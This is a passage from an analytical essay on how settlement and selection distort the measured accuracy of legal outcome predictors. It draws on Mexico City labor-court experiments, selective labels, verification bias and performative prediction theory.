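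However, the first experiment also included a third group, whose results the working paper leaves out. The researchers asked these parties to talk to a conciliator but gave them no forecast. Same-day settlement rose by about 5 points in this group too, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Customized Information and Mediation on Labor Court Settlement Rates*, a summary by a research network that helped fund the work. So a conversation can raise settlement as much as a forecast, and the calculator group had both. The leaflet test doesn't separate the two effects, because nobody spent five minutes going through the leaflet with the parties.

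### Who saw the forecast

Workers attended only 18% of the hearings in the first two experiments. When they attended, 23% of suits without the calculator settled that day, and the calculator raised that rate by 15 percentage points. When workers were absent, the calculator made almost no difference, although their lawyers were nearly always there.

Workers might have chosen to attend when a settlement was already likely. The court assigned hearing times at random, and workers came more often to the earliest and latest hearings, so the researchers could use hearing times to adjust for attendance. The result barely changed when they did.

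Sadka and colleagues think many lawyers never passed the forecast on to their clients. The effect appeared only among workers with private lawyers, who typically charged about 2,000 pesos to file a suit and then took 30% of any money recovered. Most of these lawyers had more than 30 suits open at once, so they could take more risk on any one of them. A worker who had just lost her job usually had one suit and needed money soon. Only 132 suits involved a public lawyer on a fixed salary, too few to show whether those lawyers behaved differently.

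If law firms that buy commercial predictors also kept forecasts from their clients, those products would change fewer settlements than the models imply. An insurer that reads the forecast itself doesn't depend on a law firm to share it, and neither does a large company with its own legal department. By contrast, most of the Mexican workers were suing for the first time, and 38% of those surveyed had found their lawyer on the sidewalk outside the court or in its corridors.

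In the third experiment, only the worker saw the forecast, before she filed a suit or hired a lawyer. Models of private information allow for more trials in this situation, but settlements rose. One likely reason is that these workers started out far too confident. On average, they put their chance of winning at 89%, and the forecast lowered this by 6 points, still well above the 33% average that the calculator gave in the second experiment. Even this small change in beliefs seems to have been enough for some of them to settle.

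The extra settlements in the third experiment happened before anyone sued, so they would be missing from a data set of lawsuits. An evaluator who compared suits filed before and after a predictor became available could overlook this part of the selection effect.

In Gans's model, parties can pay for a forecast and hide a bad one. The experiments can't show who would do either, because the researchers gave the sheets away and, in the first two experiments, offered them to both sides.

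### Did the extra settlements last?

The researchers followed the suits from the first two experiments for about 42 months, until almost 90% had ended, to see whether forecasts caused new settlements or only sped up ones that would have happened anyway. If they only sped up settlements, judges would end up deciding the same cases. In *Bargaining through Agents* (2025), a podcast from the Oxford research center CSAE, Enrique Seira said that the effect was "constant for all these four years" and that the forecasts had caused new settlements.

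The estimates in the working paper are less certain than that. For suits in which the worker had attended, the effect fell from 15 points on the day to about 9 points after 42 months. With no lasting effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in six. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 21 points, so it includes both zero and an effect as large as the one on the first day. The evidence is somewhat stronger for workers with private lawyers, for whom the lasting effect was about 15 points, with a p-value of 0.07.

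The claim that the effect stayed constant rests on a different comparison. Sadka and colleagues compare the effect when the worker was present with the effect when she was absent, and the difference fell only from 13 points to 11. But the estimated effect when the worker was absent also fell, from slightly above zero to slightly below it.

The forecasts probably caused some lasting settlements. However, workers attended only 18% of hearings, so even a lasting increase of 15 percentage points in the settlement rate for those suits would raise the rate for all suits by less than 3 points.

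### Which cases the judges decided

By 2020, the suits from the first two experiments had ended in these ways:

| Ending | Without calculator | With calculator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled | 267 (41.3%) | 515 (47.8%) | +6.5 points |
| Worker won a ruling | 40 (6.2%) | 62 (5.8%) | −0.4 points |
| Worker lost a ruling | 174 (26.9%) | 211 (19.6%) | −7.3 points |
| Dropped or expired | 88 (13.6%) | 148 (13.7%) | +0.1 points |
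| Still open | 77 (11.9%) | 141 (13.1%) | +1.2 points |
| Total | 646 | 1,077 | |

The main differences are in percentage points, although the working paper's introduction gives them as percentages. In relative terms, lost rulings were 27% less common in the calculator group. Sadka and colleagues report no significance tests for these endings. Simple tests on the counts suggest that the differences in settlements (p ≈ 0.01) and lost rulings (p < 0.001) are unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in won rulings could easily be.

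Sadka and colleagues conclude that the extra settlements came almost entirely from suits that workers would have lost. This would fit the Priest-Klein model if the workers were clearly going to lose those suits.

But the two groups contain different mixes of suits. About half of the suits without the calculator came from the first experiment, compared with 29% of those with it. Suits in the first experiment could already be years old, and suits that settle usually do so within a year of filing, so these older suits were probably less likely to settle. For example, if the calculator had no effect, and 35% of suits in the first experiment and 55% in the second settled, the calculator group's settlement rate would still be about 4 points higher.

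The effect of attendance supports the same conclusion. If the calculator works only when the worker is present, it can't plausibly explain a 6.5-point difference across all suits. The estimates that adjust for the section of the court imply an average effect of about zero after 42 months, because a small, statistically insignificant loss with workers absent offsets the gain with workers present. The table of endings therefore overstates how much the forecasts changed the judges' caseload, perhaps by a lot.

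Workers won 40 of the 214 rulings without the calculator (18.7%) and 62 of the 273 with it (22.7%). The 4-point difference is in the direction Priest and Klein would predict, but it could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.28), and it also reflects the uneven mix of suits. The 218 suits still open could also reverse it, since there were only 487 rulings.

A smaller change is more realistic. Suppose the calculator raised the settlement rate by 15 percentage points among the 18% of suits with the worker present, and the worker would otherwise have lost all of those additional settled suits in court. Then 2.7% of all suits would move from lost rulings to settlements, and the workers' win rate would rise from 18.7% to about 20%.

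The forecasts may also have led some workers to settle strong suits. Among suits where the worker attended, very low and very high awards were both less common in the calculator group. Sadka and colleagues suggest that some of the missing high awards were in suits that would have paid the worker more after a ruling. If so, the forecasts kept some weak suits and some strong ones from reaching a ruling, and the win rate could stay much the same even though the mix of cases changed.

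### The calculator's accuracy

Sadka and colleagues don't report whether the calculator was less accurate in the suits where people had seen its forecasts. Finding out would require comparing forecasts with rulings in both those suits and the others. They have posted replication files on Zenodo, a public data archive, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Even without the individual forecasts, the rulings show how measured accuracy could change. A rule that always predicted the worker would lose would have been right in 81% of the rulings without the calculator and 77% of those with it. The rule is the same in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the cases. To detect a 4-point difference reliably, researchers would need about 1,600 rulings in each group, several times as many as these experiments produced. An analysis of the replication files could therefore detect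 a large change in accuracy but would probably miss a modest one.

The accuracy that the researchers measured before the experiments is also hard to interpret. In an appendix to another edition of the working paper, Woodruff, Sadka and Seira (2018) report 89% accuracy for the model in the later experiments, based on 432 cases. Almost exactly that many past suits had ended in a ruling, so the figure probably concerns whether a ruling led to payment. About 77% of those rulings did not, so always predicting no payment would have been right that often. The researchers also created artificial examples of paid rulings because real ones were rare, and it is unclear whether the test data included any artificial examples.

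The calculator had a selection problem before anyone used it. The researchers fitted it to finished suits, but 29% of the suits from 2011 and 2012 were still open at the time. Open suits were unlikely to settle, because nearly all settlements came within two years of filing. Among the finished suits, 63% had settled and about 9% had ended in a ruling. After allowing for the open suits, the researchers estimated that about 55% of all suits settle and 25% end in a ruling. A calculator fitted to finished suits would therefore greatly underestimate the chance of a ruling.

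The researchers told the parties about this possible bias. They also compared the finished suits with 956 that were still open and found similar wages, claims and other recorded features in both groups. This is only partly reassuring, because suits with similar recorded features can still end differently, as the estimates for rulings show. The bias should have less effect on the average settlement payment, which the researchers considered the most important number on the sheet.

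The calculator's settlement forecasts could also change the outcome they predicted. If the calculator overestimated how many suits would settle, any extra settlements it caused would make its forecasts look more accurate. The same could happen to other models that predict settlement, such as the one by Lera and colleagues. That model already ranked settlement less accurately than any other outcome, with an AUC of 0.74 compared with 0.81 for plaintiff wins.

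### Other evidence on forecasts and settlement

Randomized experiments in courts are rare. In a review cited by Sadka and colleagues, James Greiner and Andrea Matthews found only 50 in the US legal system between 1963 and 2015, mostly about mediation and other alternatives to trial. No one seems to have published a randomized trial of a commercial outcome predictor.

*Bargaining in the Shadow of the Algorithm*, an unpublished August 2025 paper by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, provides empirical evidence that predictions affect the beliefs that lead people to settle, according to Stiglitz. This supports the idea that forecasts can influence bargaining, but showing which cases are left for the courts to decide would also require data on how the disputes ended.

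The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, has long given litigants a simpler aid to prediction than AI. It tells the parties in civil appeals, well before oral argument, which judges will hear their case, partly to encourage settlement. Jordan (2007) studied this practice in *Early Panel Announcement, Settlement and Adjudication*, when no other circuit followed it. He found signs that it did encourage settlement, but the effect was "far from dramatic". He also considered how the obstacles to settlement might change the set of appeals that the judges decide.

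The effect may be weak because both sides learn the same thing. Suppose the person appealing puts his chance of winning at 60% and the other side puts it at 30%. If learning the judges' names raises these estimates to 70% and 40%, the two sides are as far apart as before. This changes how much a settlement would cost but does not make one more likely. The Mexican sheets could bring the two sides' estimates closer together because both sides had been too optimistic and saw the same forecast.

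In a 1998 letter quoted by the law blog The Race to the Bottom, Harry Edwards, the D.C. Circuit's chief judge, wrote that the policy's main purpose was the parties' convenience. He thought it was a "false assumption" that the judges' names allowed anyone to predict the outcome, but he was happy for parties who believed it to settle. The judges didn't know whether the policy had produced more settlements. If Edwards was right, the announcement could have changed which appeals the court decided without making any of them easier to predict.

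A 2019 Mexican law, which the experiments influenced, requires workers and employers to meet with a conciliator before a suit can begin, and the worker must attend in person. Sadka and Molina (2025) report that this step has reduced the number of lawsuits and raised the settlement rate. Their result concerns compulsory conciliation, so it doesn't isolate the effect of forecasts. But a calculator fitted to suits from 2011 would now be applied to a different set of cases, because those that reach court have usually been through conciliation without settling.

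## Why accuracy on decided cases can mislead

People who rely on an accuracy figure often have in mind a different set of cases from the one it was measured on. A predictor that would be right in 82% of all disputes can score 51%, 70% or 88% on the ones that courts decide, depending on which disputes reach a ruling.

### Three target populations

The broadest target population is all disputes, as if courts had decided every one. It includes disputes that are settled, dropped or never filed, so no one can observe it in full. Accuracy for this population matters to anyone who consults a forecast before knowing how a dispute will end, such as a worker deciding whether to sue or an insurer valuing a new claim. They can't limit the question to cases that reach a ruling, because the forecast may affect whether theirs does.

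The phrase "had courts decided them" is ambiguous, because a defendant who would win a contested hearing can still lose by never answering the lawsuit. For someone deciding whether to fight, the useful meaning is a ruling after both sides have presented their case.

Past court records contain only the cases decided without the predictor, a much smaller population. Vendors test their products on these cases before launch. The accuracy figure from these tests is useful to a researcher studying how judges used to rule. It is also useful to a lawyer who is among a product's first customers and whose case is already heading for a ruling, because a handful of users won't have changed which cases the court decides.

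Once many people use the forecasts, checking them against new rulings measures their accuracy on the cases decided after deployment. A lawyer whose settlement talks have failed needs this figure because her case will be one of them. A litigation funder also needs it to estimate what its unsettled cases will earn in court. An auditor who checks a product against recent rulings gets the same figure, even if the client is an insurer who needs accuracy across all disputes, including those that settle.

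### One predictor and 1,000 disputes

Suppose a calibrated predictor gives the plaintiff a 90% chance of winning in 400 disputes, a 10% chance in another 400 and a 50% chance in the remaining 200. The first 800 are clear disputes and the last 200 are even ones. If courts decided them all, the predictor would be right in about 720 of the clear disputes and, by coin toss, about 100 of the even ones. Its accuracy would be 82% and its AUC 0.88.

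Suppose that before deployment, courts decide a fifth of the disputes in each group, regardless of who would have won. The 200 decided cases then have the same mix of groups as the 1,000 disputes, so accuracy is again 82%.

In real courts, clear and close disputes are probably not equally likely to reach a ruling. If courts decided 10% of clear disputes and 20% of close ones before the product was introduced, a test on past cases would show 77% accuracy. A vendor's figure can therefore misstate accuracy across all disputes even before anyone has used the product.

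#### The parties settle most clear disputes

Now suppose both sides see the forecasts and settle most of the clear disputes. Courts decide 5% of those and still decide 20% of the even ones. That leaves 80 decided cases, half of them even. The predictor is right in 56 of the 80, so its accuracy has fallen to 70%.

The forecasts are as good as before. Courts decided 20 disputes in which the plaintiff had a predicted 90% chance, and the plaintiff won 18. Accuracy fell only because the mix changed:

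Accuracy = Σ (share of decided cases with each score × share of those the predictor gets right)

Accuracy on decided cases was 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 before deployment, and now it is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. A customer who sees this 12-point drop might cancel the product, even though accuracy fell because the product worked as intended.

#### One party knows better

An employer might hold a signed release that defeats a worker's claim but doesn't appear in any court record. The predictor gives the worker a 90% chance of winning, so she holds out for more than the employer will offer, and they end up in court. When the forecast is right, neither side has this kind of reason to reject it, and they usually settle.

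Suppose courts decide 20% of the clear disputes that the predictor gets wrong but only 2.5% of those it gets right. Of the 400 disputes in which it gives the plaintiff a 90% chance of winning, it gets 40 wrong, and courts decide eight of them. It gets the other 360 right, and courts decide nine of those. The plaintiff therefore wins nine of the 17 decided cases, or 53%, although the predictor forecast 90%.

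The same happens in reverse for the disputes rated at 10%. If courts still decide a fifth of the even disputes, accuracy on all 74 decided cases is 51%, barely better than a coin toss. Yet the predictor would have been right in 84% of the 926 disputes that never reached a ruling. It served most of the people who settled because of its forecasts well, even though its accuracy on decided cases makes it look worthless.

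#### Clear disputes end in default or dismissal

Selection can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is if many clear disputes end in default or dismissal. Suppose 20% of clear disputes end this way, while the parties settle most even disputes, leaving courts to decide only 5% of them. The predictor would then be right in 149 of the 170 decided cases, or 88%.

That calculation assumes that defaults and dismissals go to whichever side would have won a contested hearing. In practice a default goes to the plaintiff whatever the merits. If all 80 decided cases rated at 90% ended in default and all 80 rated at 10% ended in dismissal, the predictor would be right in 165 of the 170 cases, or 97%. But eight of the defendants who defaulted would have won if they had turned up. So although 97% would be the predictor's true accuracy at forecasting what courts record, it would greatly overstate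 its accuracy at forecasting who has the better case.

| How disputes reach a ruling | Decided cases | Accuracy | Forecasts of 90% that come true | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts decide a fifth of every group | 200 | 82% | 90% | 0.88 |
| Parties settle most clear disputes | 80 | 70% | 90% | 0.80 |
| One party knows when the forecast is wrong | 74 | 51% | 53% | 0.52 |
| Clear disputes end in default or dismissal, on the merits | 170 | 88% | 90% | 0.90 |

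These patterns can occur together in one court. Suppose 5% of clear disputes and 20% of even ones go to trial, and another 15% of clear disputes end in default or dismissal on the merits. An evaluator who counts only trials would measure 70% accuracy, while one who counts every ruling would measure 82%. Both calculations are correct, so an accuracy figure means little unless the vendor states which kinds of ruling it covers.

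Lera and colleagues found signs of both patterns in US civil suits, where hard cases stayed in court longer but many clear ones also ended in a ruling. Evidence for the pattern involving private knowledge is harder to find because that pattern depends on facts missing from the court record.

### When calibration survives

One formula covers all four rows of the table. Take the disputes that share a given score, and let p be the share that plaintiffs would win if courts decided them all. Let a be the chance that a dispute reaches a ruling if the plaintiff would win it, and b the chance if the plaintiff would lose. Bayes' rule gives the plaintiff's odds among the decided cases:

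Odds of a plaintiff win = p/(1 − p) × a/b

If the parties choose which disputes to settle based on the score alone, a equals b at every score and the last term is 1, so calibration stays intact. Accuracy and AUC can still change, because the number of decided cases at each score changes.

If the choice also depends on information that the predictor lacks, a and b can differ. In the example with private knowledge, selection lowers the odds among decided cases with a score of 90% from 9 to 9 × 0.025/0.2, or 1.125, a 53% chance. Among the disputes that courts don't decide, the factor is (1 − a)/(1 − b) instead, which raises the odds to about 11, a 92% chance.

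The same rule holds for diagnostic tests in medicine. A test's predictive values are the share of patients with a positive result who have the disease and the share with a negative result who don't. Its sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it detects. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that if doctors use only the test result to decide whose disease status to check, predictive values remain unbiased but sensitivity does not. Other reasons for checking can distort both.

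The legal equivalent of sensitivity is the share of plaintiff wins that the predictor had given a 90% chance. It is 72% across all 1,000 disputes, 45% when the parties settle most clear disputes, and 85% when clear disputes end in default or dismissal. In all three situations, plaintiffs win nine in ten of the disputes in which the predictor gave them a 90% chance.

Settlements can make calibrated forecasts look miscalibrated on decided cases even when they depend on information that the predictor had, because a score can discard some of that information. Suppose half the disputes rated at 90% are federal cases in which plaintiffs would win 95% of the time, and half are state cases in which they would win 85%. The forecasts are calibrated on average. But if the parties settle all the federal cases, plaintiffs win only 85% of the decided cases rated at 90%, even though the predictor knew which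 court each case was in.

Missing information can also be harmless. If some plaintiffs settle because they need money, but their claims are as strong as those of other plaintiffs with the same score, a and b remain equal.

A predictor can be well calibrated on decided cases but not on all disputes. Suppose that when it gives plaintiffs a 90% chance of winning, they would win only 80% of the time if courts decided every dispute, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the disputes they would win are 2.25 times as likely to reach a ruling as the ones they would lose, the odds among decided cases are 9 to 1, or 90%, and the overconfident forecasts look perfectly calibrated. This could happen if defendants who know they will lose tend to default, which leads to a ruling for the plaintiff, while those with a good defense persuade the plaintiff to drop the case.

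An evaluator can just as easily make the opposite mistake by concluding that the model is overconfident, or that the law has changed, because forecasts of 90% come true 53% of the time. The parties' private knowledge would produce the same figures. To tell these explanations apart, the evaluator needs some information about the disputes that courts did not decide.

### Selective labels

Machine learning researchers call data like these selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases have a known outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as its main example. A researcher can see whether a defendant missed a court date only if the judge released him. If judges detain the people they consider most likely to flee, the defendants they release are not a random sample.

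Settlement hides legal outcomes in much the same way, but two opposing parties make the choice instead of one judge. They usually know things about the dispute that aren't in the court record. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a judge has information that an algorithm lacks. For certain measures of error, the data then give only a range of possible values.

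The problem can arise even before a predictor is deployed. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the difficulty of judging a new system on data collected under the decision system it is meant to improve. A legal predictor's test data come from years when lawyers used their own forecasts to decide which cases to settle.

Sometimes the score determines which outcomes anyone sees. In the setup of *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a decision-maker learns the outcome only for people whose score reaches a cutoff. A law firm would be in this position if it accepted only clients with a predicted chance of at least 80% and took all their cases to a ruling. In the example of 1,000 disputes, its records would show 90% accuracy and perfect calibration, but the AUC would be 0.5 because every case would have the same score.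 The records would also leave out good claims that the firm had turned away, which matters if anyone retrains the predictor on those records.

*Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) uses a classification from statistics that separates harmless selection from two harmful kinds. Under "selection completely at random", the chance of observing an outcome is unrelated to anything about the case, as when courts decide a fifth of every group. Under "selection at random", that chance depends only on recorded information, such as the score. This name is misleading for lawyers, since the parties may settle very deliberately. Under "selection not at random", the chance depends on the outcome even after accounting for all recorded information, as when one party knows that the forecast is wrong.

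### Verification bias

Medical researchers call much the same problem verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm the diagnosis in only some of the patients who took a test, and researchers measure the test's accuracy on those patients alone. Begg and Greenes analyzed this bias in 1983 and proposed a correction, which assumes that doctors choose whom to check based only on the test result.

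De Groot and colleagues give examples in which checking everyone is impossible or would be wrong. If a scan for spreading cancer shows hotspots, a surgeon can sample them, but a clear scan gives the surgeon no site to sample. In a study of two prostate cancer tests, 145 of 1,000 men met the criterion for a biopsy, but 54 of those 145 never had one, for unknown reasons. An analyst can allow for the criterion, but the 54 missing biopsies are more like settlements, because nobody knows whether those men differed from the rest.

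Another error is to count a default judgment and a jury verdict as the same kind of plaintiff win, because a default is a much weaker check on who was right. De Groot and colleagues call a similar problem in medicine differential verification, in which different patients get different confirming tests. In one study of whether a simple arm movement could rule out a broken elbow, patients who failed the movement test were to have an X-ray, while those who passed mostly got a phone call a week or so later. The movement test seemed to rule out fractures well, but when de Groot and colleagues re-estimated its reliability by X-ray alone, the result fell below the 97% that doctors wanted.

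A model can perform much worse on untested patients than on tested ones. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients who had an invasive heart examination. The models predicted which of these patients would need a procedure to restore blood flow, with AUCs between 0.74 and 0.77. Among patients whom doctors never sent for testing, their scores ranked the risk of a serious heart event within 30 days worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.38 and 0.48.

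The untested patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so the researchers had to use a different outcome for them, which makes the comparison imperfect. But their explanation is convincing. Doctors rarely order an invasive examination for someone with a normal ECG unless they have another reason to worry, such as symptoms or a blood test result. Among the patients they examine, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease. A model trained on those patients learns this link, which doesn't hold for everyone else.

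The models did better when trained to recognize types of heart attack that show up clearly on an ECG, with AUCs between 0.68 and 0.71 in untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, had an AUC of only 0.31.

The same could happen with lawsuits. If a claim that looks weak on paper reaches a ruling only when the plaintiff has a strong witness, weak-looking claims will win surprisingly often in the decided cases. A predictor trained on those rulings would be too optimistic about the many weak-looking claims that have no such witness. It would then be more accurate on decided cases than on all disputes, the reverse of the earlier example with private knowledge.

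### Restriction of range

Restriction of range occurs when a sample covers only part of a variable's range, which usually makes that variable look less useful for prediction. University admission tests are the standard example. Among students admitted to a selective university, test scores may predict later grades only weakly, partly because nearly all of those students scored well.

When the parties settle most clear disputes, the scores of the decided cases cluster around 50% and the AUC falls from 0.88 to 0.80. When courts mainly decide clear disputes, the scores are more spread out and the AUC rises to 0.90. Restriction of range therefore results from selection on the score and, unlike the private-knowledge problem, needn't affect calibration.

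The narrow range of scores in Stiglitz's test of Supreme Court forecasts would tend to lower the AUC of even a very good model. It is also a reason not to compare his 82% accuracy directly with a figure from trial courts, where many easily predicted default judgments may raise accuracy.

His results also show how much accuracy can depend on the mix of cases. The model was right in only six of the ten criminal procedure cases, and without them its accuracy would have been 87% instead of 82%. Ten cases are too few to settle why, but Stiglitz suggests that selection may explain part of the difficulty, because a defendant facing prison has good reason to pursue arguments that a company would abandon. If so, the law of criminal procedure might be as predictable as other law, even though the cases that reach the Court are harder to predict.

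A restricted range of cases can also hide the difference between a good predictor and a mediocre one. Lera and colleagues' full and basic-facts models rarely disagreed about the filings with the most certain forecasts, but when they did, the full model was right 90% of the time and the basic-facts model 2%. For the least certain filings, they disagreed far more often and were right about equally often. A law firm that compared two products only on hard cases that had survived to a late stage might conclude that the cheaper one was just as good. An insurer that relied on that conclusion to sort new claims could lose money.

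### Information leakage

Information leakage can inflate accuracy figures regardless of which disputes settle. It occurs when a predictor's input contains facts that would not be available when a real forecast is made.

*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 clearly used suitable data, and another three might have. Most of the others gave the model the facts as the court had stated them in its judgment, which is the easiest text to obtain. Some reported accuracy as high as 98% or 99%.

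Removing the verdict from the text doesn't solve the problem. Witnesses may change their accounts during a case, and the judge must often decide whose version to believe before writing up the facts that matter for the result. Tippett and colleagues, whom Medvedeva and McBride quote, call such passages "highly selective summaries of the original case record".

In an experiment with cases from the European Court of Human Rights, the best F1 score (a measure that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, with a maximum of 1) was 0.92 when models used the facts from final judgments, but 0.64 when they used the facts that the court had published before its decision. Only one of the papers that predicted outcomes from text written beforehand reported accuracy above 70%.

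A language model's training data can also include the outcomes it is asked to predict. Kapoor and colleagues point out that GPT-4, when it was new, could solve most of the programming problems published before its training data ended in September 2021, but not later ones, probably because it had memorized at least part of the answers. A language model asked to "predict" a well-known ruling from 2019 may likewise have been trained on it. Testing on rulings made after training avoids this problem.

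Leakage inflates a predictor's measured accuracy, while selection can raise or lower it. An evaluator can remove leakage by restricting the input to documents that existed at the time of the forecast, but the selection effect remains. For instance, the European court publishes its early summaries only after it accepts an application, and only for some cases. Someone deciding whether to apply has no summary to enter, and the test cases exclude every application that the court rejected. Medvedeva and McBride note that studies that use lower-court rulings to predict appeals have a similar gap, because many losing parties never appeal.

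### Flattering base rates

Accuracy can also be high simply because one outcome is common. The US Supreme Court has historically ruled for the petitioner, the side that asked it to hear the case, at least 66% of the time, according to Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*

Stiglitz's model was nine percentage points more accurate than always predicting a reversal, but it did much better on reversals, the more common outcome. It correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only seven of the 15 decisions in which the Court upheld the lower court. The second figure is more useful to someone defending a lower court's ruling.

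Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, found a subtler version of the problem in language models. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. All four models, since overtaken by newer ones, came out before the term opened, so their original training could not have included the rulings. They predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that conventional measures overstated the models' ability.

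Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes reflected the usual ideological split among the justices. A forecaster can get many votes right without analyzing the dispute by assuming that each justice will side with their usual allies. The models also predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds. Accuracy on individual votes can hide such failures. If a case ends 5–4 and a model's only error is one of the five majority votes, it predicts the wrong winner despite getting eight of nine votes right.

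Selection also changes the base rate, so it can distort even a comparison between the predictor and a simple rule on the same cases. In the example of 1,000 disputes, plaintiffs would win half if courts decided them all, so the predictor's 82% accuracy is 32 points better than always choosing the plaintiff. Now suppose many defendants default, so that courts decide 20% of the disputes rated at 90% but only 5% of the others. If those rulings still follow the merits, plaintiffs win 72% of the decided cases. The predictor's accuracy rises to 86%, but its advantage over the simple rule falls to about 15 points.

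## Performative prediction and distribution shift

When a predictor's accuracy falls, vendors usually retrain it on recent cases. Retraining can make the forecasts worse if the predictor influenced which of those cases courts decided. Since 2020, machine learning researchers have studied the general problem as performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the data later used to evaluate or retrain the predictor. Most of their theory assumes that every outcome eventually becomes visible, which is rarely true of legal disputes.

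### Forecasts that come true or defeat themselves

A forecast can be self-fulfilling, making the predicted outcome more likely, or self-defeating, making it less likely. If a predictor gives a claim a 20% chance of winning, good lawyers may turn it down, and the plaintiff may then lose because she had to argue it alone. In the self-defeating case, a plaintiff who learns that a judge will probably dismiss her suit can avoid dismissal by rewriting the complaint.

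The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would always spoil themselves in this way. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the reply that Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon gave in the 1950s. They wrote the outcome as a function of the forecast:

y = R(ŷ)

Here ŷ is the forecast, y is the outcome it leads to, and both lie between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump, at least one forecast will come true if published. The graph of R is then an unbroken curve from the left side of a square to the right side, so it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

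Suppose defendants work harder when they expect to lose, so the plaintiffs' win rate falls linearly from 70% after a forecast of 0% to 50% after a forecast of 100%. A forecast of 58% would then be correct, because it leads to a win rate of 58%.

### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this idea from one forecast to a model that scores many cases. They write the model's adjustable numbers, or parameters, as θ (theta). Deploying the model leads to a particular mix of cases, D(θ), which covers both their recorded facts and their outcomes. Standard machine learning theory treats that mix as fixed. When it depends on the model, the quantity to minimize is the performative risk:

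PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], for z drawn from D(θ)

In this formula, z is a single case and ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the forecast was. A common choice is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the plaintiff wins and 0 if the defendant wins. E means the average. Performative risk is therefore the model's average error on the cases that arise once people are using it.

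A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all available models. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, meets a different condition:

θ_PS = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], for z drawn from D(θ_PS)

A stable model fits the cases that follow its deployment at least as well as any other model does, so retraining it on those cases gives the same model again.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable model and an optimal one with a coin whose bias shifts toward the forecast. A legal version might involve judges who lean toward what the software predicts. Suppose that plaintiffs with a written contract win 70% of the time if nobody sees a forecast, and those without one win 30%. For each percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the real chance of winning moves 0.2 points in the same direction. The stable model forecasts 75% and 25%, which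 match the actual win rates. The optimal model forecasts 83% and 17%, although plaintiffs with a contract then win only 77% of the time. Its forecasts are too confident, but they move the real chances far enough from 50% that its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.183 instead of 0.188.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to a low error "steering", as opposed to "learning". Steering is a particular danger when the score covers only decided cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 disputes, a predictor whose forecasts led the parties to settle all 200 even disputes would be 90% accurate on a representative sample of the rest, without having become any better at predicting.

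Perdomo and colleagues describe retraining as a repeated step:

θ_(t+1) = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], for z drawn from D(θ_t)

The vendor collects the cases decided after the current model was deployed, fits the best model to them, deploys it and repeats the process. With the judges who lean toward forecasts, a forecast that starts at 70% for written contracts moves to 74%, then 74.8%, and soon settles at 75%.

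Retraining is certain to converge like this if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity, ε (epsilon), is the most the mix of cases can shift per unit change in the model's parameters. γ (gamma) describes how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit. β (beta) describes how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the error, which the vendor uses to decide which way to adjust the model. When the condition holds, each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together if ε is small.

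For a single forecast scored by squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition requires that a one-point change in the forecast change the observed win rate by less than one point. Perdomo and colleagues also give examples in which retraining never converges when any one of the assumptions fails.

These theorems describe idealized responses, and there is little field evidence on how real environments respond. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, know of no study that measured how a real environment responds by deploying a series of models. Most experiments add a simulated response to an existing data set.

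### Three effects on court data

Deploying a prediction model can change which disputes arise, how they end, or which outcomes people see. People who can predict the law may obey it and avoid a dispute. A judge who trusts a forecast may rule differently because of it. Parties may also settle different disputes, which changes the court outcomes people see even if each dispute would have ended the same way in court as before.

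The 2020 framework covers new disputes and changed outcomes, because D(θ) can include any change in the facts, the results or both. D(θ) can also represent the decided cases alone, but a model that is stable under that definition fits only those cases, and the theory then doesn't apply to disputes that settled. To include settled disputes, a researcher must add a model of observation, which gives the probability that a dispute reaches a ruling given its facts, its forecast and who would win.

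Whether a settlement changes the outcome a tool predicts depends on what that outcome is. Extra settlements changed the outcome that the Mexico City calculator was forecasting. If a tool forecasts who would win in court, the same settlements only leave that unknown.

Machine learning researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the data changes. In covariate shift, the mix of recorded facts across cases changes, but cases with the same facts have the same chance of each result as before. In label shift, the share of wins changes, but the mix of facts among won cases stays the same, as does the mix among lost cases. In concept shift, the chance of each result changes for cases with the same recorded facts.

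| Effect of deployment | Type of shift | Does the 2020 framework cover it? |
|---|---|---|
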